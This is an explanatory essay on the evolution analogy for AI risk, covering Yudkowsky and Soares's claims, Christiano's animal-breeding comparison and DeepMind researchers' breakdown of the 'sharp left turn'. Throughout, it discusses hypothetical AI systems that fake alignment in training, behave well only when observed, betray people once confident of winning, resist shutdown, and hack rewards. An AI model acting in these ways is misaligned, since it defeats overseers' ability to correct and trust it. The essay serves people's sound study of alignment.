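# What Paul Christiano and DeepMind researchers accept and reject in the evolution analogy for AI

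## What is the evolution analogy meant to show about AI?

The evolution analogy compares natural selection, which produced human beings, with the training process that produces an AI system. For hundreds of millions of years natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, yet humans, the most intelligent animals it produced, now use contraception. Writers on AI risk use the analogy to warn that if so much selection for one result produced minds with other goals, a company that trains a model to be helpful cannot assume that helping will be the model's goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, have done most to spread the argument, and their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* devotes a chapter to it. They use it to make three independent claims, about an AI's goals, how fast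 its abilities grow, and whether its alignment (its fit with what its developers intend) keeps pace with those abilities.

### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection requires that organisms differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that some inherited differences lead to more surviving offspring than others. The genes behind the useful differences then become more common. Macmillan's textbook chapter *2.1 Evolution* says that natural selection "has no intention and strives toward no goal".

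Biologists measure the advantage as fitness, which in its simplest form is the average number of offspring that survive to breed. Suppose pale moths leave three such offspring each and dark moths leave four, offspring have their parents' color, and the two kinds start equally common. After seven generations, there are (4/3)⁷, or about 7.5, dark moths for every pale one, so dark moths make up 88% of the population.

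Inclusive genetic fitness counts both an animal's own offspring and the help it gives to relatives that carry copies of its genes. *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (Rubin, 2024) starts from the puzzle of species in which some members never reproduce. A sterile worker ant, for example, can still spread its genes by helping its relatives. A gene for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number its relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For ordinary full siblings *r* is one half, so a gene for giving up one child to let a sister raise three more would spread, because 1.5 is greater than 1.

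A current AI model is a set of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for each input. They start out random. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), in training the model receives an input and produces an output, and an automatic procedure then shifts every weight slightly, depending on whether that weight made the right answer more or less likely. The procedure repeats this billions of times. Each step of this method, called gradient descent, replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the measured error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η is a small step size.

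*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares natural selection with gradient descent. Yudkowsky and Soares write that both blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour is right, and that neither acts on wants directly. But natural selection had to fit everything into some three billion DNA bases, about 750 megabytes, at a handful of bits per generation, and genes shape a brain only indirectly. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the model itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this makes the AI case less hopeful, even though finer control might seem to help. Because genes had so little room for instructions, coding for real friendship was a compact way to build an animal that looked like a good friend, whereas a large model has room to learn how friends talk without becoming one. They may be right,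 but this argument uses evolution as a contrast with AI rather than as a precedent for it.

### The goal claim

The goal claim is that selecting hard for one thing does not produce a mind that wants that thing. Contraception is the standard example. For most of human history, sex led to children often enough that genes for enjoying sex spread. Those genes gave people a desire for sex but not a desire to maximise copies of their DNA, and a couple who use a condom satisfy the desire they have without having children. Evolutionary biologists use contraception like anyone else, so ignorance does not explain this. Soares relies on this point in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Apes could not reason about genetic fitness, so nobody could expect them to eat or mate for its sake, but humans can reason about it and still eat because food tastes good. He adds that clever people are eager to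 make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their appetites with fitness calculations.

Natural selection did not make humans care only about reproduction, though a mind could. Yudkowsky described such a mind in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. It would not need hunger, because it would eat only out of the knowledge that starved animals leave no offspring, and it would never invent condoms or cookies. In June 2022, Yudkowsky used the human case as point 16 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, would kill everyone. He argues that even intensive training on an exact measure of error does not by itself give an AI an internal representation of that measure that it will keep pursuing in new surroundings. Alignment researchers use the term inner misalignment for cases where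 a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

Chapter 4 of the book, "You Don't Get What You Train For", illustrates the claim with a story, which *IABIED Book Review* retells. Two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One expects them to care only about fitness, and so to eat only what nourishes them. The other expects them to have various drives that merely correlated with fitness in the past, and is proved right when humans make sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. AI Frontiers draws the parallel with a model that developers reward when people express approval. Given more power over its surroundings than it had in training, the model might drug people into expressing happiness, or pursue something as remote from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar.

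The single case of human evolution refutes the idea that strong selection for a result always produces a mind that wants that result, but it doesn't show how often, or how far, a mind's goals differ from what was selected for. Yudkowsky says he also has theoretical reasons, and there is separate evidence from AI. The *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment with the video game CoinRun, which the reviewer could not find in the book. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so training could not distinguish the two goals. The experiment also suggests a partial remedy, which is to vary the coin's position during training, but nobody could make a comparable change for early humans.

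### The jump claim

The jump claim is that general ability can arrive suddenly, as it did in humans. Soares notes that the animal records for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity rose sharply once humans built machines. Humans reached the Moon without a long period of selection for rocketry, using abilities that had evolved for other purposes. Soares expects some AI to master physics, bioengineering and psychology in the same way, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. His argument doesn't require the AI to redesign itself, since humans outstrip chimpanzees without being able to rewrite their own brains.

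Point 15 of *AGI Ruin* adds a timescale to the analogy. Yudkowsky counts roughly 50,000 years from the start of the human takeoff, with farming appearing about 40,000 years in and effective contraception arriving in a burst near the very end. That is fast for natural selection, but it is also about two thousand human generations. The comparison leaves open which measure of speed applies to an AI whose developers can stop training and examine it.

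This is the least defended of the three claims. Soares lists the replies he usually hears: that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, that humans may not be so far above the trend, and that culture was responsible and will already exist when an AI arrives. He declines to argue the point further in that post.

### The lag claim

The lag claim is that alignment does not keep up when capabilities spread to new domains. Yudkowsky writes in point 21, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Here, "generalize" means to keep working in situations that training did not cover.

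His reason is that training gives feedback on false beliefs but not always on wrong goals. Suppose a model believes that paper bridges can carry lorries. Eventually a prediction fails, the measured error rises, and gradient descent corrects both the belief and the bad reasoning behind it. If the model instead has a goal that matches its developers' wishes in every training case but departs from them elsewhere, no error appears and nothing corrects the goal. Accurate beliefs about the world also agree with one another, so training on many subjects pushes models toward the same way of thinking, but it doesn't push them toward the same goals. Soares pictures ability as a well that systems slide into while their goals remain free to vary.

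Soares illustrates the danger with an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its staff use video games to train an AI to pursue objectives that they state in English, to let certain characters remove it from the game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The training works, but then the system's abilities spread far beyond the games. It still applies what it learned about thinking clearly, but it no longer accepts being shut down, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running. The system has lost its corrigibility, which is its willingness to let the people responsible for it correct, change or shut it down. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for a rapid rise in ability during which the methods that had kept a system aligned stop working.

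On this view, an AI's good behaviour before a left turn is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Soares says this of language models answering moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He compares them to chimpanzees, which follow human cues better than squirrels do, though this is no reason to think an enhanced chimpanzee would be more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up hunger for the sake of fitness. He admits that this makes his position inconvenient to test. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a left turn, though he does not specify the thresholds.

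Because this claim is so hard to test in advance, the case for it has to rest on the mechanism it proposes. The obvious objection is that developers can look for cases in which the model's goal differs from theirs and train on those. Yudkowsky replies in *AGI Ruin* that nobody can safely stage the cases that matter most, such as a real opportunity to overpower the operators. He expects that training on toy versions of these cases would teach the AI fixes that fail later.

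A reader can accept some of the three claims and reject others. An AI could have the wrong goal from the start but show it while still weak, with years left to retrain it. Its abilities could grow slowly and still improve faster than its alignment, or they could jump suddenly without changing a well-trained goal.

### Is fitness a goal at all?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, LessWrong contributor Kaj Sotala rejects the analogy's premise that natural selection aimed at fitness. He argues that it favoured particular traits, such as dark wings on moths in sooty cities and pale wings once the air cleared, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favoured them. Someone who breeds moths for paleness raises the fitness of the genes for paleness, but it would be odd to say the breeder is optimizing for fitness. In humans, the traits that selection favoured included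 wanting sex, wanting children and caring for them, and people still want all of these. He adds that foragers limited their families by infanticide long before modern contraception. If he is right, an AI trained on one constant criterion should stay closer to it than the analogy suggests. A commenter, leogao, grants most of the biology but replies that the argument from evolution never required a single fixed objective, only drives that persist while their consequences change. Abstract drives such as curiosity or the fear of death leave the choice of action to reasoning, so they can lead to behaviour that no ancestor displayed, such as eradicating smallpox. Sotala accepts this weaker version of the analogy, on which behaviour may drift some unknown distance from what training intended, but rejects a stronger one, on which human history shows that the drift will be catastrophic. According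 to leogao, the case for inner misalignment requires only the weaker version. That version still supports the claim about goals, but it doesn't estimate how far behaviour will drift, and the forecasts of extinction depend on that distance.

In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob Cannell argues that humans are a triumph by the measure of gene copies, more than four orders of magnitude above a typical great ape species, so any mismatch between brains and fitness has done little harm. Cannell treats fitness as evolution's utility function, the ranking of outcomes that it optimizes. His opponent, TechneMarke, concludes during the exchange that evolution has no such function, and that it therefore makes little sense to call humans misaligned with it. TechneMarke still keeps the analogy, because a process selected very hard for one thing and built a mind that tries to do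 another. TechneMarke has the stronger argument about what minds want, since a large population can be a by-product of people pursuing other ends. Cannell's point weakens the inference from a wrong goal to a ruinous result. But he acknowledges that the comparison with a whole species fails if a single AI suddenly takes over the world, so his optimism depends on rejecting that scenario.

### The researchers in between

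In 2022 Paul Christiano was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded after leading work on language-model alignment at OpenAI. He had earlier helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. His reply to Yudkowsky, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", appeared in June 2022 and includes a short passage on animal breeding. Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah were research scientists on DeepMind's alignment team. In August 2022 Krakovna published "DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments", a summary of where some of the team agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky's list. A two-part post, "Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model", breaks Soares's scenario into separate claims. Part 1, by Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong, came out the same month, and part 2, by Krakovna,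 Varma, Kumar and Shah, followed in November. All of them were writing for themselves, not for DeepMind.

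## Why does Christiano prefer animal breeding as the comparison?

Paul Christiano accepts most of the goal claim. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), two of the points on which he agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky concern what training puts into an AI. But he disagrees with using natural selection to predict how badly AI training will go. He prefers to compare training with animal breeding, because a breeder chooses which animals reproduce, whereas nobody directed natural selection.

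### What he concedes

In Agreement 15, Christiano accepts that training an AI to maximise a reward does not, in general, produce an AI that wants reward. He adds that once a system is capable enough, a very wide range of motives would lead it to behave well in training, because doing well in training is how an AI keeps its influence over the world. For example, a model that wants to help its users and a model that wants to copy itself onto as many computers as possible will both answer questions properly and have the same measured error, provided the second model understands that developers retrain models that misbehave.

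In this respect the concession goes further than the evolution analogy. Early humans who enjoyed sex did not know natural selection existed, so they were not having children to fool it.

In Agreement 16, Christiano says he thinks an AI's good model of its environment is more robust than a learned habit such as "generally being nice". He applies this even to an AI that only imitates what a person would write while trying to be nice. Such an AI would eventually be more likely to imitate the process that produced the writing, which is the actual person, lapses included, than to become nice in general. Mistakes in the data also favour the model of the environment. If a tired rater approves a confident but wrong answer about tax, a model of the rater predicts that approval and a habit of honest helpfulness does not, so gradient descent favours the model of the rater. In a footnote, Christiano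 adds that the AI learns these errors too, and copies them in new situations where they could be catastrophic.

One commenter endorsed nearly all of the post but wanted to know more about the AI and its training before judging whether it would learn a model of the world or "just being nice", and expected to be unsure even then. This reservation seems fair because Christiano gives a reason to expect one outcome but no way to estimate how often it would happen.

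### Disagreement 18

Christiano calls natural selection a "relatively weak analogy" for machine learning, mainly because people can deliberately shape how they train a model. He writes that animal breeding would be a better analogy, and that it suggests a "different and much more tentative conclusion". He imagines a programme that breeds humans for corrigibility and friendliness, and makes two predictions about it.

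Christiano expects that the humans produced by such a breeding programme would quite likely be corrigible and friendly across the present range of human behaviour, meaning people about as clever as today's doing roughly what people do today. If the smartest of the currently friendly humans ran the programme carefully and without stopping, he thinks it would plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

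So Christiano does expect it to break down somewhere. His more hopeful prediction also requires each generation of breeders to be friendly already and clever enough to judge the next. It doesn't cover a company that trains a model to be friendly once and then lets its abilities grow without further checks. Christiano thinks developers can meet these conditions because no foreseeable way of building AI requires a leap from low intelligence to high, so they can keep training as intelligence gradually rises. If abilities jumped instead, the breeders would not be clever enough to judge the next generation. In agreement 14, he similarly says there is probably no fixed reward that he would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as it could, and that he is most optimistic about rewards that get smarter in parallel with the AI.

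Christiano makes the comparison in five sentences, in a list that he describes as "mostly stated without argument". The commenter who had hesitated over agreement 16 was also "pretty uncertain" about what the breeding experiment would produce. Another commenter was more optimistic because people who are high in some trait tend to see it as a virtue and try to strengthen it. Altruistic people often want to be more altruistic, so humans bred for friendliness might try to become friendlier still. But the commenter also noted that selfish people try to get rid of their altruistic "weaknesses". This kind of self-improvement would reinforce whatever trait the breeder had actually instilled, even if it was the wrong one.

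### The fuller argument of 2018

Christiano had argued this at greater length four years earlier, in a comment on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky's 2018 critique. Another commenter had quoted an interview in which Yudkowsky extended the goal claim to any method of producing general intelligence that resembles current ones. Christiano gave three reasons to doubt that the human case shows how hard the problem is.

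One reason is that nothing in evolution was aimed at robustness, which means making a goal hold up in new conditions. Christiano compares it to using existing machine learning with "zero effort to avoid catastrophic generalization failures". The outcome proves that such failures exist, but not that they are hard to prevent. Even in 2018, he says, a team that wanted an AI to care about some goal X would train it on cases where X and other likely goals call for different actions, and on cases where the AI seems to be unobserved. The team would also try to find out what the AI was thinking and use that to build trickier cases.

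His next reason concerns the overseer, whoever or whatever judges the AI's behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares tend to answer the point about robustness by assuming a huge gap in intelligence between the overseer and the AI. Christiano finds this unreasonable because before anyone has an extremely capable AI, they will have, or could choose to train, a slightly less capable one that can help oversee it. He also had a more ambitious scheme, amplification, which combines many copies of an AI into a group more capable than the system it trains, but he says the argument needs only an overseer a little less smart than the AI.

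Finally, he thinks docility is an easier target than a precise goal. He considers training an AI to be corrigible much closer to breeding a docile animal than to breeding one that cares about "some particular complex thing". He saw a reasonable chance that humans could breed a race of docile superhumans with the basic methods they have.

MIRI's side granted in reply that evolution's lack of effort weakens the analogy. They added that everyone doing safety work at MIRI and OpenAI believed some engineering that evolution did not do would produce safe AI, but disagreed about what kind and how much. Their only comment on docility was that the point seemed "closely connected to important underlying disagreements".

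The interview gives some idea of those disagreements. Yudkowsky said that getting an AI to put two identical strawberries on a plate, without destroying the universe, would be at least 90% of the work. He thinks the difficulty lies in giving a powerful system any chosen goal at all, and if he is right, choosing a modest one makes the task only slightly easier. Christiano's view makes more sense if corrigibility has what participants in the thread called a "broad basin", meaning that a roughly corrigible system will help people find and fix its remaining faults, so the first attempt can be somewhat wrong. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an AI pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia, puts the same dispute in numbers. Doomimir supposes that a survivable future requires 100 bits of precision in the AI's goals, which means hitting one possibility in 2¹⁰⁰, or about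 10³⁰. Simplicia suspects that less precision is needed. Neither has a way to measure how much is needed, and Christiano doesn't offer one in his comment.

### Could a breeder tell the sincere from the rest?

Suppose a breeder wanted to produce people who value genetic fitness for its own sake, which natural selection failed to do. Contraceptives weren't available while human desires were evolving, but the breeder could hand them out, see who declines them, and breed only from those people. Someone who merely enjoys sex would take the contraceptives and be excluded. This follows Christiano's advice to train on cases where the intended goal and alternative goals lead to different behavior.

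But some people may decline them for other reasons. Perhaps the breeder houses and feeds the chosen families well, and a few subjects have worked out what the breeder is looking for. They will refuse contraceptives for as long as the programme lasts and use them afterwards. Say that out of 1,000 people, 10 sincerely value fitness, 10 pretend to, and 980 do neither. After the test 20 remain, and half of them are pretending. The test has raised the share of sincere people from 1% to 50%, which is a great improvement on what nature managed. Repeating it achieves nothing more. The general rule is that

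odds after the test = odds before × (chance that a sincere subject passes ÷ chance that a pretender passes),

and here both chances are 1.

To do better, the breeder needs a test in which pretenders act differently, such as leaving contraceptives where nobody seems to be watching. If that catches nine of the ten pretenders, ten sincere people and one pretender remain, which raises the sincere share to 91%. But the remaining pretender is probably the best at recognising tests, and will pass that skill on if it is heritable. Christiano also suggests finding out what the subject is thinking, which doesn't depend on fooling anyone but requires a reliable way to read thoughts.

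The main difficulty for Christiano's analogy is one he concedes in agreement 15, that an AI could pretend to have the trait it is being selected for. Animal breeding has succeeded with animals that could not fake the trait, because they did not understand what the breeder was selecting for. An AI capable enough to worry about might fake it.

A late comment under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* objects to the idea of training continuously as intelligence rises. The commenter argues that the important question is whether good behaviour learned while an AI is cooperating carries over to situations where it could betray people. An AI would switch to betrayal suddenly, once it was confident of winning, so there would be no earlier betrayals to train against. Christiano's list contains a partial answer. Researchers can study in advance how AIs might change their outward behaviour to look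 more aligned, and they already have toy models of alignment failures. Another commenter adds that AIs may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. That is plausible if abilities grow gradually and some of the early systems are rash. But a patient system that waits until it can win would give developers no failed attempts to learn from, and continuous training would not prevent the betrayal it was meant to prevent.

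### Traits the breeder did not choose

Breeding can also go wrong without any deceit. Doomimir cites farmers who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop and got more aggressive hens, because a hen can come first either by laying more or by bullying the others into laying less. He also cites an experiment that selected insects for small subpopulations and got insects that ate larvae instead of restraining their breeding.

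Simplicia accepts both cases but blames the breeders for not thinking carefully about what they were rewarding. This seems right for the hens, since a farmer who ranked whole coops by total output would have stopped rewarding bullies. But the farmer has to notice the bullying first, and a similar problem would be harder to notice in a neural network, whose workings nobody fully understands.

Defenders of the original analogy make a similar point with tigers, which are bright orange because the deer they hunt cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection hid tigers from deer but did not constrain how their colour looks to humans. On this view, training will shape the traits of an AI that developers check and leave others strange, more so than with dogs, because a breeder starts with an animal whose nature is already well known. But the example also counts against them, because selection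 did give tigers the camouflage they needed. An unchecked trait is dangerous only if it matters later, so the argument has to show that some of an AI's unchecked traits will matter.

In the 2018 thread, Yudkowsky called this worry "X-and-only-X". A trainer can check for a property X, but wants a system optimised for X alone, and not also for a harmful Y that the final output would not reveal. Christiano proposed two steps. First, a more capable overseer with access to the weaker system's internal workings would detect when that system had chosen an action partly for the sake of Y. Developers would then search for situations where the system was especially likely to behave badly, or for proofs that it would not. He offered these as research directions, and agreed in the same discussion that nobody was claiming to be done with the alignment problem.

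Something similar to the bullying hens has since happened in AI training. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated settings too. Anthropic published a paper in November 2025 on a case that began with reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect its reward by cheating at a task instead of doing it. Nobody had selected for the wider misbehaviour, so the case counts against any simple belief that developers get the traits they reward. It still fits Christiano's analogy reasonably well, because a breeder who sees an unwanted trait can change the programme, and developers did see this one. They could not have responded in this way if the AI had hidden the trait.

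### Is training an AI easier than breeding an animal?

Breeding may itself be a poor guide to AI, and people disagree about whether it makes alignment look too easy or too hard. Christiano's critics point out that friendly humans already exist, so a breeder would only have to make a common trait more common, whereas nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start from. Simplicia agrees that breeders depend on traits already present in the animal, but concludes that training can do more than breeding. Nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English, yet developers train language models to do it from a blank slate. She attributes this to dense supervision, since a developer can specify the wanted output for billions of separate inputs, while natural selection gave feedback only on which genes spread.

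She also cites researchers who trained a network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. They looked inside the network and confirmed that it had learned a method for modular addition, the skill they had trained it for. Doomimir answers that such a result holds for particular data and a particular training method, and is no general assurance about what an AI will want. He adds that developers have optimised helpful-seeming assistants to seem good. This repeats agreement 15, which the arithmetic result does not address, because a network that adds numbers has no motive to hide.

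The starting point also matters because an AI need not have a human's evolutionary history. When a participant in the 2018 thread objected that even ordinary humans betray the people they work for, Christiano replied that a human agent brings along a huge pressure towards misalignment from "all of the agents' evolutionary history and cognition". *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, makes a related argument against the claim that competition among AIs will give them the instincts for self-preservation and dominance typical of evolved creatures. It draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent agents direct selection from above, the less Darwinian the process is, and the paper treats AI development as a form of domestication, in which people can select for docility, obedience and non-aggression. This is a good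 reply to anyone who expects AIs to inherit animal selfishness, but agreement 15 doesn't depend on such inheritance, since an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to protect its influence.

AI training may have another advantage over natural selection, which could not have made humans care directly about genetic fitness because humans had no concept of it until recently. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that AIs will plausibly have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness much earlier in their development, which makes those concepts more likely to structure their motives. The essay acknowledges that a system can know what a word means without caring about what it describes. Agreement 16 suggests this might happen because a model of what people call honest helps an AI predict their approval, whether or not the AI values honesty.

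*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is the fullest later version of Christiano's comparison and combines several of these points. Its main example is the dog. People bred wolves into companions over about ten thousand years, and the breeds that attack humans unprompted are mostly, though not exclusively, those bred for aggression. The essay argues that AI developers are better placed than dog breeders, because a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation and gradient descent does not. But it doesn't treat dogs as proof that the method is safe, since a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace humans with better owners, who played with it more and loved it more deeply. The essay's remedy is to breed for intelligence and good aims together, and to stop often to check the animal's aims as it gets smarter. Christiano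 had asked for much the same in 2022 when he put the smartest of the friendly humans in charge. This approach works only while the breeders can tell a loyal dog from one that is pretending to be loyal until it has a chance to act otherwise.

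## Does the rise of human abilities predict a sudden jump in AI?

Christiano thinks the rise of human abilities probably doesn't predict a sudden jump in AI. In disagreement 10 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says Yudkowsky's belief in sharp gains comes partly from an analogy with primate evolution that is "being applied poorly". He calls the position "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and finds hard thresholds in ability even less plausible. Disagreement 9, the point about continuous training that his breeding comparison relies on, means that alignment methods never have to survive one drastic shift. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's view depends partly on the nature of AI changing a lot, and he expects that it won't.

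Christiano still expects rapid progress, and thinks AI could go from doing a tiny part of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. But he expects people to see weaker systems first. Companies train AI to do impressive things, so gradient descent selects against a system that hides what it can do. Before any AI can design molecular nanotechnology, another will have done something slightly less impressive. He also expects AI to get better at AI research gradually, and thinks a system able to double the pace of that research would greatly speed up alignment research too.

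### What was natural selection selecting for?

Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He defines it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even that would be unlike anything in economic history. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year it takes more than 23 years. His main argument is that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one, and a slightly worse AGI would have almost as big an impact, so the worse one should arrive first and transform the world first.

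Chimpanzees are the obvious counterexample to Christiano's view, since they are close relatives of humans and have built nothing comparable. He considers this the best argument against him. He replies that chimpanzees were selected for success at being chimpanzees, which has little to do with making technology, doing science or building up a culture. There may have been simple changes that would have made them far better at all of these, but there was little selection pressure for such changes. As an animal and its surroundings change, however, different skills become useful. Once selection began to favour abilities that had mattered little before, they could improve very quickly.

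Christiano argues that a process improves steadily on the narrow measure it selects for but can jump on any other measure. AI companies select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise steadily. One objection is that evolution selected for fitness all along, and human intelligence has greatly increased it. Christiano answers that selection can't look ahead to the skills that will help an animal's distant descendants, and that it acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less from shared knowledge than the group does. He accepts that a skill can suddenly start to matter within a single training run, but doesn't think this happens to machine learning as a whole.

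He adds that the more probable this story is, the less anyone should learn from the human case. Let *p* be the probability one would have given the story before looking at primates, and suppose that the story, if true, makes a human-style jump almost certain. The jump then had a probability of at least *p* even if intelligence has no general tendency to arrive suddenly, so seeing it can multiply the odds of such a tendency by at most 1/*p*. For example, someone who gives the story a probability of one half and starts with odds of 1 to 4 on the tendency should end with odds of at most 1 to 2, a rise from 20% to no more than 33%.

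Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in a chat published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He grants that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim at general ability. But he argues that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a few changes to something like a chimpanzee brain must have been enough to open up many fields at once. He takes this to be a fact about how minds can be built, whatever selection was aiming at. He accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance by noting that the human case was different and then assuming smooth progress by default. He also denies that a machine with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. His example is the Wright brothers, who built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed.

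These positions are partly compatible. Yudkowsky has a good argument that a shortcut to general ability exists, and Christiano has a good explanation of why evolution took so long to find it. Whether AI jumps suddenly depends on whether developers could also miss a shortcut for years and then stumble on it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's essay, suggests they could. It gives only a 30% chance that developers continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement, and notes that the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*. An idea found late may also have a bigger effect, because developers will have more computing power to use with it.

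The critique also describes how culture could have taken off without any change in what selection favoured. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *f*, the skill lasts on average for 1/(1 − *f*) learners. Raising *f* from 90% to 95% doubles that from 10 to 20, so a small improvement in memory or attention can greatly increase what a group accumulates. Even so, the author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Christiano gave one about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

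### The DeepMind researchers take the scenario apart

Part 1 of "Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model" asks what Soares's scenario actually claims. Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Phuong call it their "current distillation" of the scenario, so they don't necessarily believe the claims they list:

- **Claim 1:** an AI's abilities generalise far, to many domains that its training did not target.
- **Claim 1a (optional):** its abilities in different domains generalise at the same time.
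- **Claim 1b (optional):** they generalise in a sudden transition and not continuously.
- **Claim 2:** alignment techniques that used to work fail during this transition.
- **Claim 3:** humans can't prevent the transition or align the system during it, because they don't notice in time or can't make progress fast enough.

The scenario can happen without the optional claims, though they make it more dangerous. It needs claim 1, since nobody is going to train an AI specifically to disempower humanity. In a January 2023 interview, Krakovna said she doubted that the internet contains many effective plans for disempowering humanity. An AI would have to go beyond its training data, as the Go program AlphaGo did with Move 37, which no human had thought of.

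As noted in a discussion under the post, humans satisfy claim 1. But this shows only that such a mind is possible, and the scenario also requires that AI developers be likely to find and build one.

The post uses evolution mainly to suggest how claim 1 could come true. Human culture changed faster than human genes because people learn and pass on knowledge outside the process that selects their genes. An AI's abilities might likewise improve faster than its training alone would allow if it did much of its learning and reasoning outside gradient descent. The post credits Christiano with suggesting several ways this could happen, including a model that reasons about how to think better or sends out subagents. He can accept all of these and still expect weaker versions to appear first.

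One of the post's own suggestions is that gradient descent might replace a collection of domain-specific tricks with a general procedure for learning new skills, which would then improve the model much faster than further training would. This is the closest parallel to the human brain, which natural selection built but which learns most of what it knows within a lifetime.

A sudden jump could also come from memory. A model might write documents to itself, or its developers might let it store what it learns, until its knowledge reaches a critical point. Alignment methods tested before that point would seem to work. Restricting the memory might not help, because the model's outputs change the world and it can recover the information from later inputs.

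Longer reasoning could have a similar effect. Suppose a model finds an explanation of how to reason step by step in some domain, and can then do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day's worth. It would be more capable without any retraining.

The fourth suggestion, a capability overhang, best explains a sudden jump. Many of a model's skills improve steadily, but a single missing skill keeps it from using them well. When the model gains that skill, the others become useful all at once. The post's example is situational awareness. A model that understands how its developers train and use it can start to plan around them. The right prompt could also release abilities already in the model. Since a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, alignment techniques that work by changing the weights would have no chance to adjust for them.

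Some of this can now be tested. Models now routinely reason step by step, and this technique has a threshold, since small models gain nothing from it. But Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) report in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that average performance with it improves smoothly as models grow. So a threshold for one technique need not produce a jump in general ability, though this result doesn't rule out a more important threshold that models have yet to reach.

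Krakovna said in the interview that the post concentrates on mechanisms because the original argument was "just kind of pointing to this analogy with human evolution", and it wasn't clear how the same thing would happen in a real machine learning system. Members of her team had also understood the scenario in different ways. When she summarized the claims in the interview, she listed the rapid transition first, although the post had made it optional.

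In a later review of the post, Krakovna still endorsed the breakdown but compared it with her team's consensus threat model. That model includes claims 1 and 3 but neither 1a nor 1b, so rejecting the sudden jump doesn't answer the team's main worry. It also omits the strong form of claim 2, that existing alignment techniques are fundamentally inadequate for more powerful systems. She thought the threat model probably needs a weaker form of that claim, in which some techniques fail, for example because tools for inspecting an AI miss its deceptive reasoning.

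### Were the causes peculiar to evolution?

In 2023, the researcher Quintin Pope made the strongest case against carrying the human jump over to AI. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but death erases nearly everything it has learned, and only genetic changes reach the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, as Pope assumes, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Culture let humans keep some of that learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, Pope calculates, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. He concludes that brains had improved gradually, and that human abilities took off because people stopped losing so much of what they learned.

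AI developers, by contrast, spend most of their computing power on the model itself, and don't run billions of steps of learning only to throw the results away. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses several times the computing power of the last. If the increase is tenfold each time, all the earlier training runs together used only a ninth as much as the newest, so reusing them would add little. Pope concludes that human evolution is no evidence for a sharp left turn. He thinks a fast takeoff is possible by other routes, such as AI doing AI research, but expects those to be less abrupt and easier to study in advance.

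Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training and prefers to compare training with a person's learning over a lifetime. But he thinks Pope explains only part of human progress, because people have to select good ideas and keep building on them, as well as produce ideas and pass them on. Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data, because they can judge which ideas make sense. He argued that publicly available models could not yet do all of this to any significant degree. They could judge an idea, but they had no lasting store of knowledge to correct and build on as they worked.

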